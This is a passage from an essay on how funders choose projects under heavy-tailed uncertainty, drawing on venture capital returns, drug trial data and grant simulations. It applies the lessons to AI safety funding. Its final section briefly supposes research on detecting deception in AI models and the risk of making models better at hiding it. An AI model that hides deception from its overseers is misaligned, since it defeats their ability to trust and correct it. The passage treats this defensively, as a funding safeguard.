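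Because the projects cost the same, the example doesn't show how the rules differ in concentrating funding. If the funder could put all the money into P3 and get three times the benefit, maximising expected value would mean doing so, for a total of 60. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, tested funding rules on the publication records of about 4,400 researchers and found similar concentration. The lottery that maximised expected impact funded only five people. They attribute this to heavy-tailed outcomes and partly predictable performance, but their model also assumes that each extra dollar given to a researcher does as much good as the last. With diminishing returns, a funder would spread the money more widely.

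### Simulations of cautious and optimistic choices

Other researchers have compared similar rules in simulations, though seldom for grants. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) tests how a search algorithm should choose its final answer when its measurements are noisy. The test problem has one very good region that is hard to find and several decoys that can look good by chance. Choosing the option with the most optimistic estimate did worst, choosing the highest average estimate did better, and penalising uncertainty did best. The researchers designed the problem to make these differences visible, so the results are weak evidence of how large the differences would be elsewhere.

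Some critics want charity evaluators to penalise uncertainty too. In *GiveWell's uncertainty problem*, Noah Haber argues that GiveWell's threshold favours uncertain programmes, much as in the satisficer's curse. He recommends ranking programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th, of their estimated cost-effectiveness. GiveWell replies that it already makes sceptical adjustments, so this would correct for the same problem twice. It also admits that it cannot tell whether those adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values.

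Haber's proposal concerns uncertainty about a programme's average effect. It would not work for long shots if applied directly to outcomes. P2 to P6 all have an outcome of zero at the 20th percentile, so the rule would give the best project and the harmful one the same score.

A worst-case screen has a related weakness, because projects can pass it when the funder underestimates their risks. Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, studied this problem for limits on the risk of a whole portfolio, measured by the value that the portfolio has only a 5% chance of falling below. The optimizer's curse also makes the chosen portfolio seem safer than it is. A stricter limit reduced the actual risk but could widen the gap between actual and estimated risk. They suggest shrinking the estimates before choosing, or simulating many similar decisions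 to measure the bias.

Suppose a funder screens projects individually and rejects any whose estimated worst case is below −1,000. Five proposals all have a true worst case of −1,500, and the funder's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 500. Each proposal then has a 16% chance of passing, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five will pass. If the funder then ranks by best case, a proposal like P5 that passes the screen will rank near the top.

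### Combining several evaluators

Funders can also reduce errors by asking several people to judge each project. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated an organisation that can fund only part of a list of projects and whose evaluators each judge some types of project more accurately than others. Adding up the evaluators' rankings often led to better choices than averaging their scores, especially when money was tight. Majority voting did poorly when the organisation could fund only a few projects. Leaving the decision to one expert was best only when the organisation knew it had the right expert for each project.

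Rankings can help by limiting the effect of one evaluator's mistake. Suppose three evaluators estimate expected values correctly, except that one thinks P6 has a 1% chance of success instead of 0.1% and so values it at 50. P6's average score rises to 20, the same as P3's, and the funder picks both of them along with either P2 or P4, for a true total of 40. If the evaluators instead rank the projects and the funder adds up the ranks, the mistaken evaluator can do no more than put P6 first, however much they overvalue it. P6 then comes fourth, and the funder picks P3, P2 and P4, for a true total of 50.

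In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) compared rules of this kind on real decisions. A golden ticket lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the others would reject, much like a champion rule. Wang took 10,625 papers that a major machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which rule would have picked the papers that were later cited most. The table shows the results when the number of papers each rule could rescue was 10% of the number accepted that year.

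| Selection rule | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 points |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 points |

The last two results are too uncertain to distinguish from a lottery. Picking projects by their highest single score worked almost as well as picking them by their average, but only because projects with a high top score usually have a high average too. After adjusting for the average, a high top score gave no clear advantage.

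This is limited evidence against trusting one enthusiast. Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and used scores to guess where a reviewer might have used a golden ticket. Supporters of golden tickets also care most about rare breakthroughs, and Wang notes that average citations do not measure how well a rule finds them.

### What a funder gives up by playing safe

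The three projects that the sceptical funder picks can do at most 240 units of good in total. Someone who mainly wants breakthroughs might therefore prefer to keep P4, even if that lowers the expected value somewhat.

Vilkkumaa and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (2015). In their model, a funder who wants the highest expected value should commit long-term funding to a fairly small number of projects, while one who wants the most exceptional projects should start many and abandon a large share after an interim review. The two goals conflict most when first impressions are very unreliable but evidence improves soon after projects start.

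*Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024) adds the risk of a poor overall result to this model. In each round, the funder receives 50 small proposals and five large ones that cost ten times as much, and can afford about a quarter of the total. Small projects have an average value of 20 with a standard deviation of 3, but the errors in their first estimates have a standard deviation of 7. With these numbers, the shrinkage formula keeps only about 16% of an estimate's distance from the average, and the simulated funder makes this adjustment. Projects count as excellent if they are in the top 2% of small projects or the top 20% of large ones. The funder also has a target for the value of the whole portfolio, which is 6% below what 25 randomly chosen small projects would produce.

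| Funding policy | Excellent projects completed per round | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Only small projects, all fully funded | 0.85 | About 0% |
| Some large projects, all fully funded | 1.01 | 1% |
| Most projects reviewed halfway, about a third abandoned | 1.11 | 4% |
| Almost half of projects abandoned | 1.14 | 13% |

Accepting a little risk raised the number of excellent projects by almost a fifth. Going from the third policy to the fourth added only 0.03 excellent projects per round but tripled the chance of missing the target. The tradeoff might be different for AI safety grants, because Parkkali assumes that values are normally distributed and counts every excellent project equally. The simulated projects also can't do harm, so missing the target means only that the portfolio achieved less than planned.

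## Venture capital: what the return records show

Advocates of hits-based giving often compare it to venture capital, where some outcome records cover tens of thousands of deals. These records show that returns are very unequal, but they are much weaker evidence that investors can tell in advance which deals will return the most.

### How unequal the returns are

Venture capitalists often say that in a successful portfolio, a third of the investments fail, a third roughly return the money invested, and a third do well. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) compares this rule of thumb with data from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that uses a statistical model to help choose deals. Correlation later repeated the exercise, and *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports the results. Another large record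 comes from Horsley Bridge, which invests in other firms' venture funds.

| Record | Lost money | Returned at least 10 times the stake | Returned at least 50 times the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013, over 21,000 financings | 65% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Correlation Ventures, 2009–2018, over 27,000 financings | almost two thirds | under 4% | not given |
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014, over 7,000 investments | about half | 6% | not given |

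The figure for investments that returned 50 times the stake comes from *The tail that wags the dog*, which puts their number at about 100. Correlation Ventures counts financings, so a company that raised money several times can appear more than once.

*Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports that, in the Horsley Bridge record, the 6% of investments that returned at least ten times their cost used 4.5% of the money and produced about 60% of the returns. Levine calculates that with such a distribution, a $100 million fund with 20 average investments would get back about $206 million before fees, or roughly 10% a year. Nearly half of that would come from the top 4% of investments, or an average of 0.8 investments in a fund of 20. If each investment has a 4% chance of being in that group, the fund has a 44% chance of holding none.

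AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups, has a smaller record of 1,808 early investments. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, found that 1% of the profitable ones had returned at least 22 times their cost. A log-normal distribution, which is skewed but has a lighter tail than a power law, fitted the smaller gains well but underestimated how often investments returned more than about ten times their cost. Under that distribution, the platform's best investment, which returned more than 100 times its cost, would have been virtually impossible. Many of these gains exist only on paper because investors have not yet sold their shares.

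A record that leaves out failures can make returns look far better than they were. The economist Cochrane estimated returns from venture investments that ended in a stock-market listing or an acquisition, then corrected for the bias this selection causes. The correction lowered the estimated mean return from 698% to 59%.

All these records also end by 2019. In 2025, ten companies received 30% of the $320 billion that investors put into American venture deals, according to NVCA (2026), the industry's trade association. Figures that count every deal equally give little information about a market this concentrated.

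### What an exponent of 2.05 means

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, suggest that a power law with a parameter of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the stake fits these datasets well. A power law has two exponents that are easy to confuse. One describes the density, meaning how common returns close to a given size are, and the other is the tail index. Farina and colleagues write the density as

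f(x) = [(α − 1) / m] × (x / m)^−α

where m is the minimum return and α is 2.05. Adding up the density for all returns above x gives the chance of exceeding x:

(x / m)^−(α − 1)

The tail index is therefore 1.05. By the earlier formula for Pareto distributions, the top 1% of investments would supply 80% of all returns. If the tail index were 2.05, they would supply only 9%. Correlation's record confirms that 1.05 is the right reading.

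| | Lost money | At least 10 times the stake | At least 50 times the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation's record, 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Prediction if 2.05 is the density exponent | 67% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Prediction if 2.05 is the tail index | 88% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

But 80% is too high for real portfolios. With a tail index so close to one, 58% of the theoretical total comes from investments that return more than 20,000 times their cost, which is about what the first investor in Google reportedly made. The average investment would return more than seven times its cost, compared with about twice in Levine's example. Farina and colleagues recognise that unlimited returns are unrealistic and cap them in some simulations. With a cap of 1,000 times the stake, the top 1% supply a little under half of all returns.

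The other records point to a similar figure. If the top 6% of investments produce 60% of returns, as at Horsley Bridge, the tail index is about 1.22 and the top 1% produce 43%. Othman estimates an exponent of 2.3 for AngelList, again for the density, so the tail index is 1.3 and the top 1% of profitable investments produce 35% of the returns from profitable investments. A share between a third and a half is therefore more believable than 80%, but it is still large enough that a fund with none of these investments will usually do badly.

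### Why the best funds lose so often

Dixon found in the Horsley Bridge data that good funds lost money on fewer of their investments than bad funds did, but that the very best funds lost money more often than the good ones. The best funds made up for this with larger successes. According to Evans's *In praise of failure*, investments that returned more than ten times their cost averaged 27 times in funds that returned three to five times their capital overall, and 64 times in funds that returned more than five times.

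Evans concludes that an investor should ask "what would it be if it worked?" instead of asking whether an idea will fail, which means ranking ideas by their best case. Dixon, who used the same data and worked at the same firm, quotes advice to evaluate each investment by its expected value.

The pattern does not settle which of them is right, because it comes from sorting funds by their results. Suppose half of all funds make cautious investments and half make bold ones, and both kinds have the same expected return. The cautious funds will mostly finish in the middle, and the bold ones at the top or the bottom. The best funds would then be bold ones with many losing investments, even though boldness did not raise the expected return. The high loss rate among the worst funds fits this explanation.

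A portfolio can end up with a few enormous successes without best-case ranking. The investor Fred Wilson describes such a fund in AVC's *Losing Money*. It made 21 investments, lost all or nearly all of its money on more than 40% of them, and owed its results to five that returned between 21 and 115 times their cost. Wilson says the firm had not been "swinging for the fences" and had thought each investment was sensible at the time. The large datasets record what investments returned but not what investors expected, so they cannot show whether the deals with the largest imagined upside were the ones that succeeded.

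### Whether some investors pick better than chance

If returns are this unequal, a few investors will have spectacular records even if nobody has any skill. Knicker and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck using Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds. Their sample has 8,249 investors who had made at least two investments and 26,522 startups founded between 2010 and 2022. The startup total adds up the counts for three funding stages, so a startup that raised several rounds may be counted more than once.

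For each investor, they built 1,000 random portfolios of the same size, replacing every deal with one drawn at random from the same year, industry group and region. They then compared the average results of the random portfolios with those of the real ones.

Real investors were no more likely than random selection to produce very successful portfolios. The only reliable difference was that real investors had slightly fewer very poor portfolios. In about 18% of portfolios, none of the startups raised another round, and this share was about 2% lower for real investors than for random selection. The better investors may therefore have some ability to avoid failures, but there was no sign that they could find outstanding successes.

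Knicker and colleagues also calculated how well the top investor, the second and so on would do if everyone chose investments at random. The real top investors did no better than random choice would predict for their ranks, and tended to do slightly worse.

The weakest part of the study is how it measures returns. Public records often omit a startup's valuation, so Knicker and colleagues divide the amount a startup raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one. Suppose a startup sells 20% of its shares for $2 million and later sells 10% for $5 million. Its value has risen fivefold, from $10 million to $50 million, but its score is only 2.5. A startup that raises nothing more within three years scores zero, even if it is profitable and doesn't need the money. The measure also stops at the next round, whereas the largest venture returns build up over many years.

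The benchmark also limits the conclusion, because the random portfolios contain only startups that some investor had already chosen, and their average result equals the real average by construction. If all investors were equally good at rejecting hopeless applicants, their portfolios would still look random by this test. The random deals also come from the same year and industry as the real ones, so the test doesn't measure skill at spotting promising industries early. The study is therefore evidence that investors differ little within a sector, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they choose better than a lottery among applicants would.

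Earlier research found more evidence of skill. Knicker and colleagues cite Kaplan and Schoar, who found in 2005 that good performance tends to persist. They also cite Korteweg and Sørensen, who concluded in 2017 that skill explains part of the difference between funds, but that returns are too noisy to identify the skilled managers reliably. Persistence could also come from reputation, since founders may offer their best deals to investors who are already famous, and the random benchmark does not account for such advantages.

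A calculation shows how these findings can be consistent. Suppose an ordinary investor has a 4% chance of a large success with each investment, and a skilled one has an 8% chance. After 20 investments each, the ordinary investor will have at least as many large successes as the skilled one 43% of the time. Skill that doubles the rate of success would be extremely valuable, but a single fund's record would hardly reveal it.

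### One enthusiast or a consensus

The scores investors gave before deciding are better evidence about how to choose, but firms seldom release them. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses scores from an American venture capital firm that runs a startup accelerator, a short programme of funding and training for young companies. Just over 7,000 startups applied between 2017 and 2019. The firm's 24 judges gave more than 18,500 scores and accepted 120 startups.

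The judges first scored applications on their own, out of 100, and they disagreed a great deal. Their scores for the same startup had a standard deviation of 17 points. If the firm had screened applicants by their lowest score at this stage, in effect giving every judge a veto, almost half of the 120 startups it eventually chose might never have reached an interview.

After two rounds of interviews and group discussion, the firm ranked startups by their average score. Fitzgerald and Ray compared this consensus rule with a champion rule, which would have ranked startups by their highest single score. The two rules gave mostly the same results, so the comparison covers only the 48 startups that the consensus rule alone would pick and the 63 that the champion rule alone would pick.

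| Outcome | Consensus picks compared with champion picks | Startups with data |
|---|---|---|
| Out of business | 11 percentage points less likely | 111 |
| Later funding rounds | somewhat more | 111 |
| Total money raised later | no clear difference | 97 |
| Latest valuation | about 32% lower | 79 |

The champion picks failed more often, and their valuations were about 46% higher on average. This fits the theory of champion rules, which predicts more failures and some larger successes. Fitzgerald and Ray describe the champion rule's results as much more variable, but these are comparisons of averages, so the greater variability is an inference from the higher failure rate and valuations.

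The valuation result is also uncertain. Its 95% margin of error runs from almost no difference to champion picks being worth more than twice as much. The result covers only startups with a known valuation after they applied, which leaves out many of the failures. If 70% of the consensus picks and 59% of the champion picks survived, and the surviving champion picks were worth 46% more, the champion rule's expected value would be about 23% higher. If the surviving champion picks were worth only 10% more, the consensus rule would have the higher expected value.

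The firm invested in the consensus picks and rejected the champion picks, which also complicates the comparison. The accelerator gave each company it accepted between $150,000 and $200,000 and 12 weeks of training, so some of the difference in survival may come from that help rather than from better selection. The champion picks reached their higher valuations without the accelerator, which makes those valuations more impressive.

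Fitzgerald and Ray also found that when judges scored applications alone, they gave 8% to 11% higher scores to startups with a founder who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. These judges' scores also predicted the startups' performance less accurately. The effect disappeared after joint interviews and discussion. A fund that lets one enthusiast decide would therefore do well to let the other judges question the applicant first, even if they have no vote.

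Startups that the firm chose after the interviews were 14 percentage points less likely to go out of business than those it would have chosen from the solo scores. Here too, only the startups it chose received the firm's money and training. The interviews also gave judges new information about the founders, so the improvement may not come from discussion alone.

### What carries over to AI safety funding

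The strongest lesson for AI safety funders is that neither one great success nor a run of failures is much evidence about a grantmaker's judgement, if the value of grants is nearly as unequal as venture returns. To assess that judgement, a funder would need records of many decisions, including the forecasts made at the time and the projects it turned down. The accelerator's scores were informative because the firm kept all of them.

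The venture records are a poorer guide to choosing projects, because no venture investment could lose more than the amount invested. In Levine's fund, the top 4% of investments bring in almost $100 million and the total profit is $106 million. If another 4% did almost $100 million of harm, nearly all of that profit would disappear.

Investors also have to consider the price. CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, traces venture returns to the price paid for the shares, the proportion of money that avoids total loss, and the frequency of extreme gains. Ranking deals by their best case takes only the last into account. The price scales every outcome, and an exciting best case tends to raise it. Walker (2026) reports in *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money* that the top 5% of seed deals reached a median valuation of $174 million, up from $62 million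 a year earlier. An investment that would have returned 50 times its cost at the lower price returns only 18 times at the higher one. A grantmaker doesn't buy shares, so it has no similar price to alert it that other funders have already noticed a fashionable project and that its own money will add less.

Investors also get feedback from later prices. When a startup raises another round, new investors put their own money behind an estimate of its value, and a sale or stock-market listing eventually sets a final price. This feedback is slow and patchy, since 41% of unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). But a safety grant has no final sale. The nearest equivalent is another funder's decision to support the same team, and that funder usually knows no better whether the earlier work made a catastrophe less likely.

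Investors can protect themselves by spreading their money. Othman simulated investors who each picked ten of AngelList's 1,808 deals at random. After fees, an investor who put an equal amount into every deal would have beaten 74% of these investors, because most of them had none of the largest successes. An earlier analysis of seed deals, *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019), simulated ten-year periods and found that fewer than 10% of investors would beat such a broad portfolio, even if they had some skill.

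Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, studied 10,665 investors on AngelList. Fewer than half of those with three or fewer investments were in profit, compared with almost 90% of those with 90 or more. Koh and Othman acknowledge that this may be because better investors make more investments. AngelList also sells funds that spread money widely, so it may benefit from the finding.

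A safety funder benefits from spreading its money over more projects only if the average project is worth funding. In most of Farina and colleagues' simulations, larger portfolios were less likely to lose money, and with more than 200 investments the risk was close to zero. But when they simulated an investor with poor judgement, whose average investment returned less than it cost, spreading the money over more startups made a loss more likely. Similarly, if projects of some kind do more harm than good on average, funding more of them makes the portfolio more likely to do net harm.

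## Drug pipelines: success rates and inflated forecasts

Drug companies face a problem much like a funder's, because most of the compounds they test will fail and a few will earn enormous profits. Unlike venture capital records, drug company records include goals set before testing and measurements of harm as well as benefit.

Before each stage of testing, a company estimates what the drug is worth. The consultant Gary Summers gives the usual formula in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019):

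expected value = probability of technical success × net present value if launched

The probability of technical success is the chance that the drug passes its remaining trials and wins approval. Net present value is the total of the drug's future profits, with later profits counting for less because money is worth more the sooner it arrives. The company then compares the result with the cost of the remaining trials.

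Ranking drugs only by their value if launched would be close to ranking them by their best case, though that value averages strong and weak sales. The formula also requires a chance of success, which the company can start estimating from the success rate of similar drugs.

### How often drugs succeed

*Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases in which companies usually test a drug on people. Phase I tests rising doses on a small number of people, generally healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety. Phase II tests whether the drug works, and at what dose, in a small group of patients. Phase III tests the chosen dose on many more patients.

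The often-quoted 10% chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market comes from a 2014 analysis, which put it at 10.4%. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, repeated the analysis with 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 and found that the chance had fallen to 6.7%.

| Stage | Share that pass | Number left from 1,000 entering Phase I | Chance of approval at the start of the stage |
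|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 | 14.1% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 | 50.5% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 | 91.8% |

At these rates, about 15 programmes enter Phase I for every one that wins approval, and the profits from that one have to cover the costs of the other 14. This is one reason new drugs cost so much to develop. Estimates range from $318 million to $2.8 billion per drug, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

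The base rate also depends heavily on the disease. Chancellor found rates of 19.1% for blood diseases, 8.4% for infectious diseases, 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. A respiratory drug worth $1.5 billion if launched therefore has an expected value of about $68 million when it enters Phase I, before trial costs. A blood disease drug worth $500 million if launched has an expected value of about $96 million, so ranking the two by their value if launched would put them in the wrong order.

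Even with this much data, the base rate depends on what counts as a project. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average success rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, about twice Chancellor's figure. One reason is that they count each drug once, while Chancellor counts each combination of drug and disease. If a company tests a drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, its success rate is 100% by the first method and 25% by the second.

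Schuhmacher and colleagues report success rates from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. The Amgen figure seems to be a mistake, since their table lists 13 approvals from 95 drugs, which is 14%. With that corrected, the companies' rates differ no more than they would by chance if every company had the same true rate of 13%. AbbVie sold Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug that brought in nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. A company with a low success rate can therefore still earn a great deal, although Humira went on sale before the period the study covers.

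Chancellor similarly argues that if companies chose drugs only for their chance of success, they would develop near-copies of existing drugs and neglect diseases such as Alzheimer's, where most attempts fail. A falling success rate may partly reflect a greater willingness to take risks. But Phase III success rates have fallen too, and failures at that stage are the most expensive.

Base rates can also go out of date when methods change. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that drugs small companies developed with the help of AI recently passed Phase I 75% of the time, far more often than comparable drugs. They did about as well as other drugs in Phase II, and too few have finished Phase III to compare. If the 75% Phase I rate applied to every programme in the table and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would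 rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. But the group of AI-assisted drugs is small, and industry-wide success rates were the same as a year earlier.

### Why Phase II results look too good

A company takes a drug into Phase III only if its Phase II results are promising. The optimizer's curse therefore applies, and the drugs that go forward tend to do worse in the larger Phase III trials than they did in Phase II.

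In the Phase II trial of the lupus drug anifrolumab, for example, 62.6% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 40.2% on a placebo. In the first of two Phase III trials, the response rates were 36.2% on the drug and 40.4% on the placebo. In the second, the drug's response rate was 18 percentage points higher than the placebo's, compared with 22 points higher in Phase II. *Understanding and adjusting for the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study* (Qu, Du and colleagues, 2020) found no clear difference in the design or the patients to explain why the first Phase III result differed from the Phase II result.

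In *Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions*, Wiklund and Burman (2021) calculate the likely size of this bias. In their model, drugs entering Phase II have an average true effect of 1. Each trial compares two equal groups of patients, and the company continues if the result is statistically significant. The table shows the results if true effects follow a log-normal distribution, in which most drugs have a modest effect and a few have a large one.

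| Patients in each group | Result needed to continue | Share of drugs that continue | Their average Phase II result | Their average true effect | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.86 | 21% | 2.52 | 1.42 | 77% |
| 50 | 1.18 | 39% | 1.79 | 1.33 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 57% | 1.44 | 1.24 | 16% |
| 200 | 0.59 | 75% | 1.22 | 1.14 | 7% |

The selection works, because the drugs that continue are better than average. But with 20 patients per group, a drug with the average effect of 1 can pass only if its measured effect is almost twice its true effect. Wiklund and Burman also tried two other distributions, and in both the overestimate was about 34% with 20 patients per group and 3% or 4% with 200.

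An inflated estimate can also make a good drug fail. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. Suppose a company assumes the true effect is 1.79, the average result in the second row, and enrolls enough patients in a Phase III trial to give it a 90% chance of success. If the true effect is 1.33, the trial will have only about 55% of the patients it needs, and its chance of success will be about 67%.

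Wiklund and Burman propose a simple discount. If true effects follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, small effects are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer. The company should then subtract about

2σ² / (Nμ)

from the Phase II result, where N is the number of patients in each group and σ is the standard deviation of individual patients' results. In the units of the table, that is 0.9 with 20 patients in each group and 0.09 with 200. A result of 2 would shrink to 1.1 in the smaller trial and to 1.91 in the larger one. Unlike the shrinkage formula for normally distributed values, this rule subtracts the same amount from a high result as from a low one.

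The rule still removed much of the bias when true effects were log-normal. Another prior, in which half of all drugs were useless and the rest clustered around a strong effect, did worse because it sometimes raised a modest result that should have been lowered. All the priors had the same average, so knowing how good projects are on average is not enough to correct an estimate well.

Drug companies can check such assumptions against past trials. Wiklund and Burman collected 1,077 industry Phase II trials from a public register and found that the log-normal and exponential distributions fitted the results reasonably well. In most of these trials, the effect was smaller than the company had apparently planned for. Many other trials on the register did not report the necessary figures, and their results may well have been worse.

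Qu and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly instead estimate the prior from earlier drugs for the same disease. When they applied this method to diabetes and immunology drugs that had been through both a small study and a large one, it seemed to remove most of the bias. In *A class of computational methods to reduce selection bias*, Zhan (2024) notes that several reviews of past trials found smaller effects in Phase III.

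Small trials also reject many good drugs. Wiklund and Burman imagine testing 200 existing drugs on hospital patients with COVID-19, with 50 patients in each group. They assume that 20% of patients die under standard care and that three quarters of the drugs do nothing. About nine useless drugs and nine useful ones would go on to Phase III, and the other 41 useful drugs would be dropped. If a drug that really cut mortality to 15% passed, it would appear on average to have cut it to 10%. A funder who relies on cheap pilots could likewise abandon most of the good projects and overestimate the ones that remain.

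### Forecasts of profit

Selection also inflates estimates of what a drug will earn. Summers applies Smith and Winkler's case of three equally good options to drugs worth $100 million each. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of $75 million, the highest forecast averages $163 million.

Summers then simulated thousands of drugs whose true profits followed a very skewed distribution. To generate forecasts, he added unbiased errors about as large as those found late in development. He defined a blockbuster as a drug with at least five times the average profit. Forecasts of blockbuster profits were on average double the true profits. Very few drugs are blockbusters, so many of those forecasts were for ordinary drugs whose profits had been greatly overestimated. After allowing for trial costs and failures, Summers estimates that companies overvalue the drugs they take into Phase III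 by 25% to 45%.

He uses this to explain why the return on late-stage drug development at 12 large companies fell from 10% to 2% over eight years. The optimizer's curse can explain why returns are lower than companies expected, but it would explain a decline only if forecasts had become noisier or companies had become more selective. Other causes are therefore probably involved.

The 75% error in the example comes from a 2013 study by Cha, Rifai and Sarraf, who compared 1,700 forecasts by outside analysts with the actual sales of 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts* reports that more than 60% of the forecasts were wrong by over 40%, and a sizeable number were more than 160% too high. Tataru's *Commercial pharma forecasts are surprisingly inaccurate* (2020) reports that forecasts made a year before launch differed from actual peak sales by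 71%, and were still off by 45% six years after launch. The example's assumption of very noisy forecasts is therefore realistic.

The same study is weaker evidence that forecasts are generally too high. According to a passage quoted in *Spread the wings of uncertainty*, the median error was within 4%. But a sales forecast can be more than 160% too high and never more than 100% too low, so the average error could still be well above zero. Analysts also made many of these forecasts after Phase III, when trial results had removed some of the optimism from Phase II.

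A better test is whether the highest forecasts disappoint most. EP Vantage's *Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013) reviewed five years of forecasts for expected blockbusters and near-blockbusters. The products with the highest forecasts often disappointed, while some with low forecasts did far better than expected, as in the simulation. More recent evidence also shows large errors. Deloitte's *Key factors to improve drug launches* compared forecast and actual sales for drugs approved between 2012 and 2017 and found wide variation. L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* reports that 40% of products fell more than 20% short of the forecasts made just before launch.

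All these comparisons concern the sales of drugs that reached the market. A company choosing drugs after Phase II must forecast profits several years earlier, probably with larger errors. The evidence therefore supports Summers's assumption about noise and the direction of his result, but the figures of 100% and 25% to 45% still depend on his simulations.

His correction uses the shrinkage formula to move each forecast towards the average for drugs of the same class. The class average gets a weight of ε, the share of the variation in forecasts that is noise. A drug company can estimate ε from its industry's records of past drugs in the class. The variance of those drugs' actual earnings, divided by the variance of their forecasts, gives 1 − ε. Using a different method, Summers estimates that ε is between 67% and 76% for drugs that have just finished Phase II.

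Suppose a drug has a forecast value of $600 million if launched, the class average is $100 million and ε is 70%. The corrected forecast is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 600 = $250 million. With a 50.5% chance of approval, the drug's expected value falls from $303 million to $126 million. If Phase III costs $150 million, the company should stop, although it would have expected a $153 million profit under the original forecast. Summers advises testing the correction on old forecasts before using it, which is sensible because the formula suits normally distributed values but drug profits are very skewed.

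In his simulations, choosing the drugs with the highest expected value worked best only when noise made up less than about 70% of the variation in forecasts. Above that level, it was better to simplify the decision, ignore the noisiest data, limit the cost of failures and stay flexible. The 70% threshold depends on the typical costs and profits of drugs, so it doesn't directly apply to grants. But forecasts for AI safety projects are probably noisier than forecasts of drug profits, so a funder without good data might also do better with a few reliable criteria than with a detailed calculation.

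### Stage gates and harm to patients

A stage gate is a point where a project must meet a set standard to get money for the next stage. Drug companies write their standards for efficacy, safety and market potential into a target product profile. Schuhmacher and colleagues explain that a drug succeeds only if it meets both those standards and the regulator's. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* models a simple gate between Phase II and Phase III, where the company continues only if the Phase II estimate reaches a threshold chosen beforehand.

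Li, Chick and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Then Confirm*, use a similar threshold for the final trial. The new drug's average result must be at least

η + zσ / √L

where η is the average result of the best existing treatment, σ is the standard deviation of patients' results, L is the number of patients, and z is 1.96 if the company accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that is no better. If the existing treatment scores 50, σ is 20 and the trial has 100 patients, the new drug must score at least 53.9. Li and colleagues count a drug as approved if it passes this test, but as successful only if it is also truly better than the existing treatment.

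Researchers can also set rules for stopping a trial early. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, trials that could have stopped early for lack of benefit but reached the end generally overestimate the effect only slightly. The bias can be larger when researchers compare several treatments and keep the ones that are ahead. Grantmakers who renew the best-looking projects in a group can overestimate those projects' effects in the same way.

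Companies now stop more drugs in Phase I trials. Chancellor found that the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. These trials used to be mainly safety checks, but companies increasingly include patients and look for early signs that the drug works.

The gates also limit harm. Phase I trials start with few people and raise the dose gradually, so a dangerous drug can injure fewer people. Later trials compare patients on the drug with a control group, so researchers can tell side effects from problems the patients would have had anyway. An independent committee usually monitors a large trial and can recommend stopping it if the drug seems harmful.

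These safeguards are necessary because the company's formula counts harm only if it reduces profits or the chance of approval. Li and colleagues show how to count harm directly. They give each year of healthy life a value, for example £20,000, then subtract the costs of the treatment and its complications. If a drug gives a patient an extra half-year of healthy life, costs £4,000 and causes complications that cost £7,000, its net benefit is £10,000 − £4,000 − £7,000 = −£1,000. A trial that measured only the extra half-year would make this drug look worthwhile.

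### What a safety funder could copy

Even without a database, a funder can write down a project's chance of success separately from its value if it succeeds, and can set conditions for continued funding before making the first payment. For example, a grant for detecting deception in AI models could require the method to work on models that the team had not used to develop it. The funder could also agree in advance to stop the project if the research made models better at hiding deception, and let someone with no stake in the project make that decision. Stopping would offer less protection than it does in a drug trial, because it can't undo a dangerous publication.

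Funders could also retest promising results on new evidence, as drug developers do, and discount the results of small pilots more than those of large ones.

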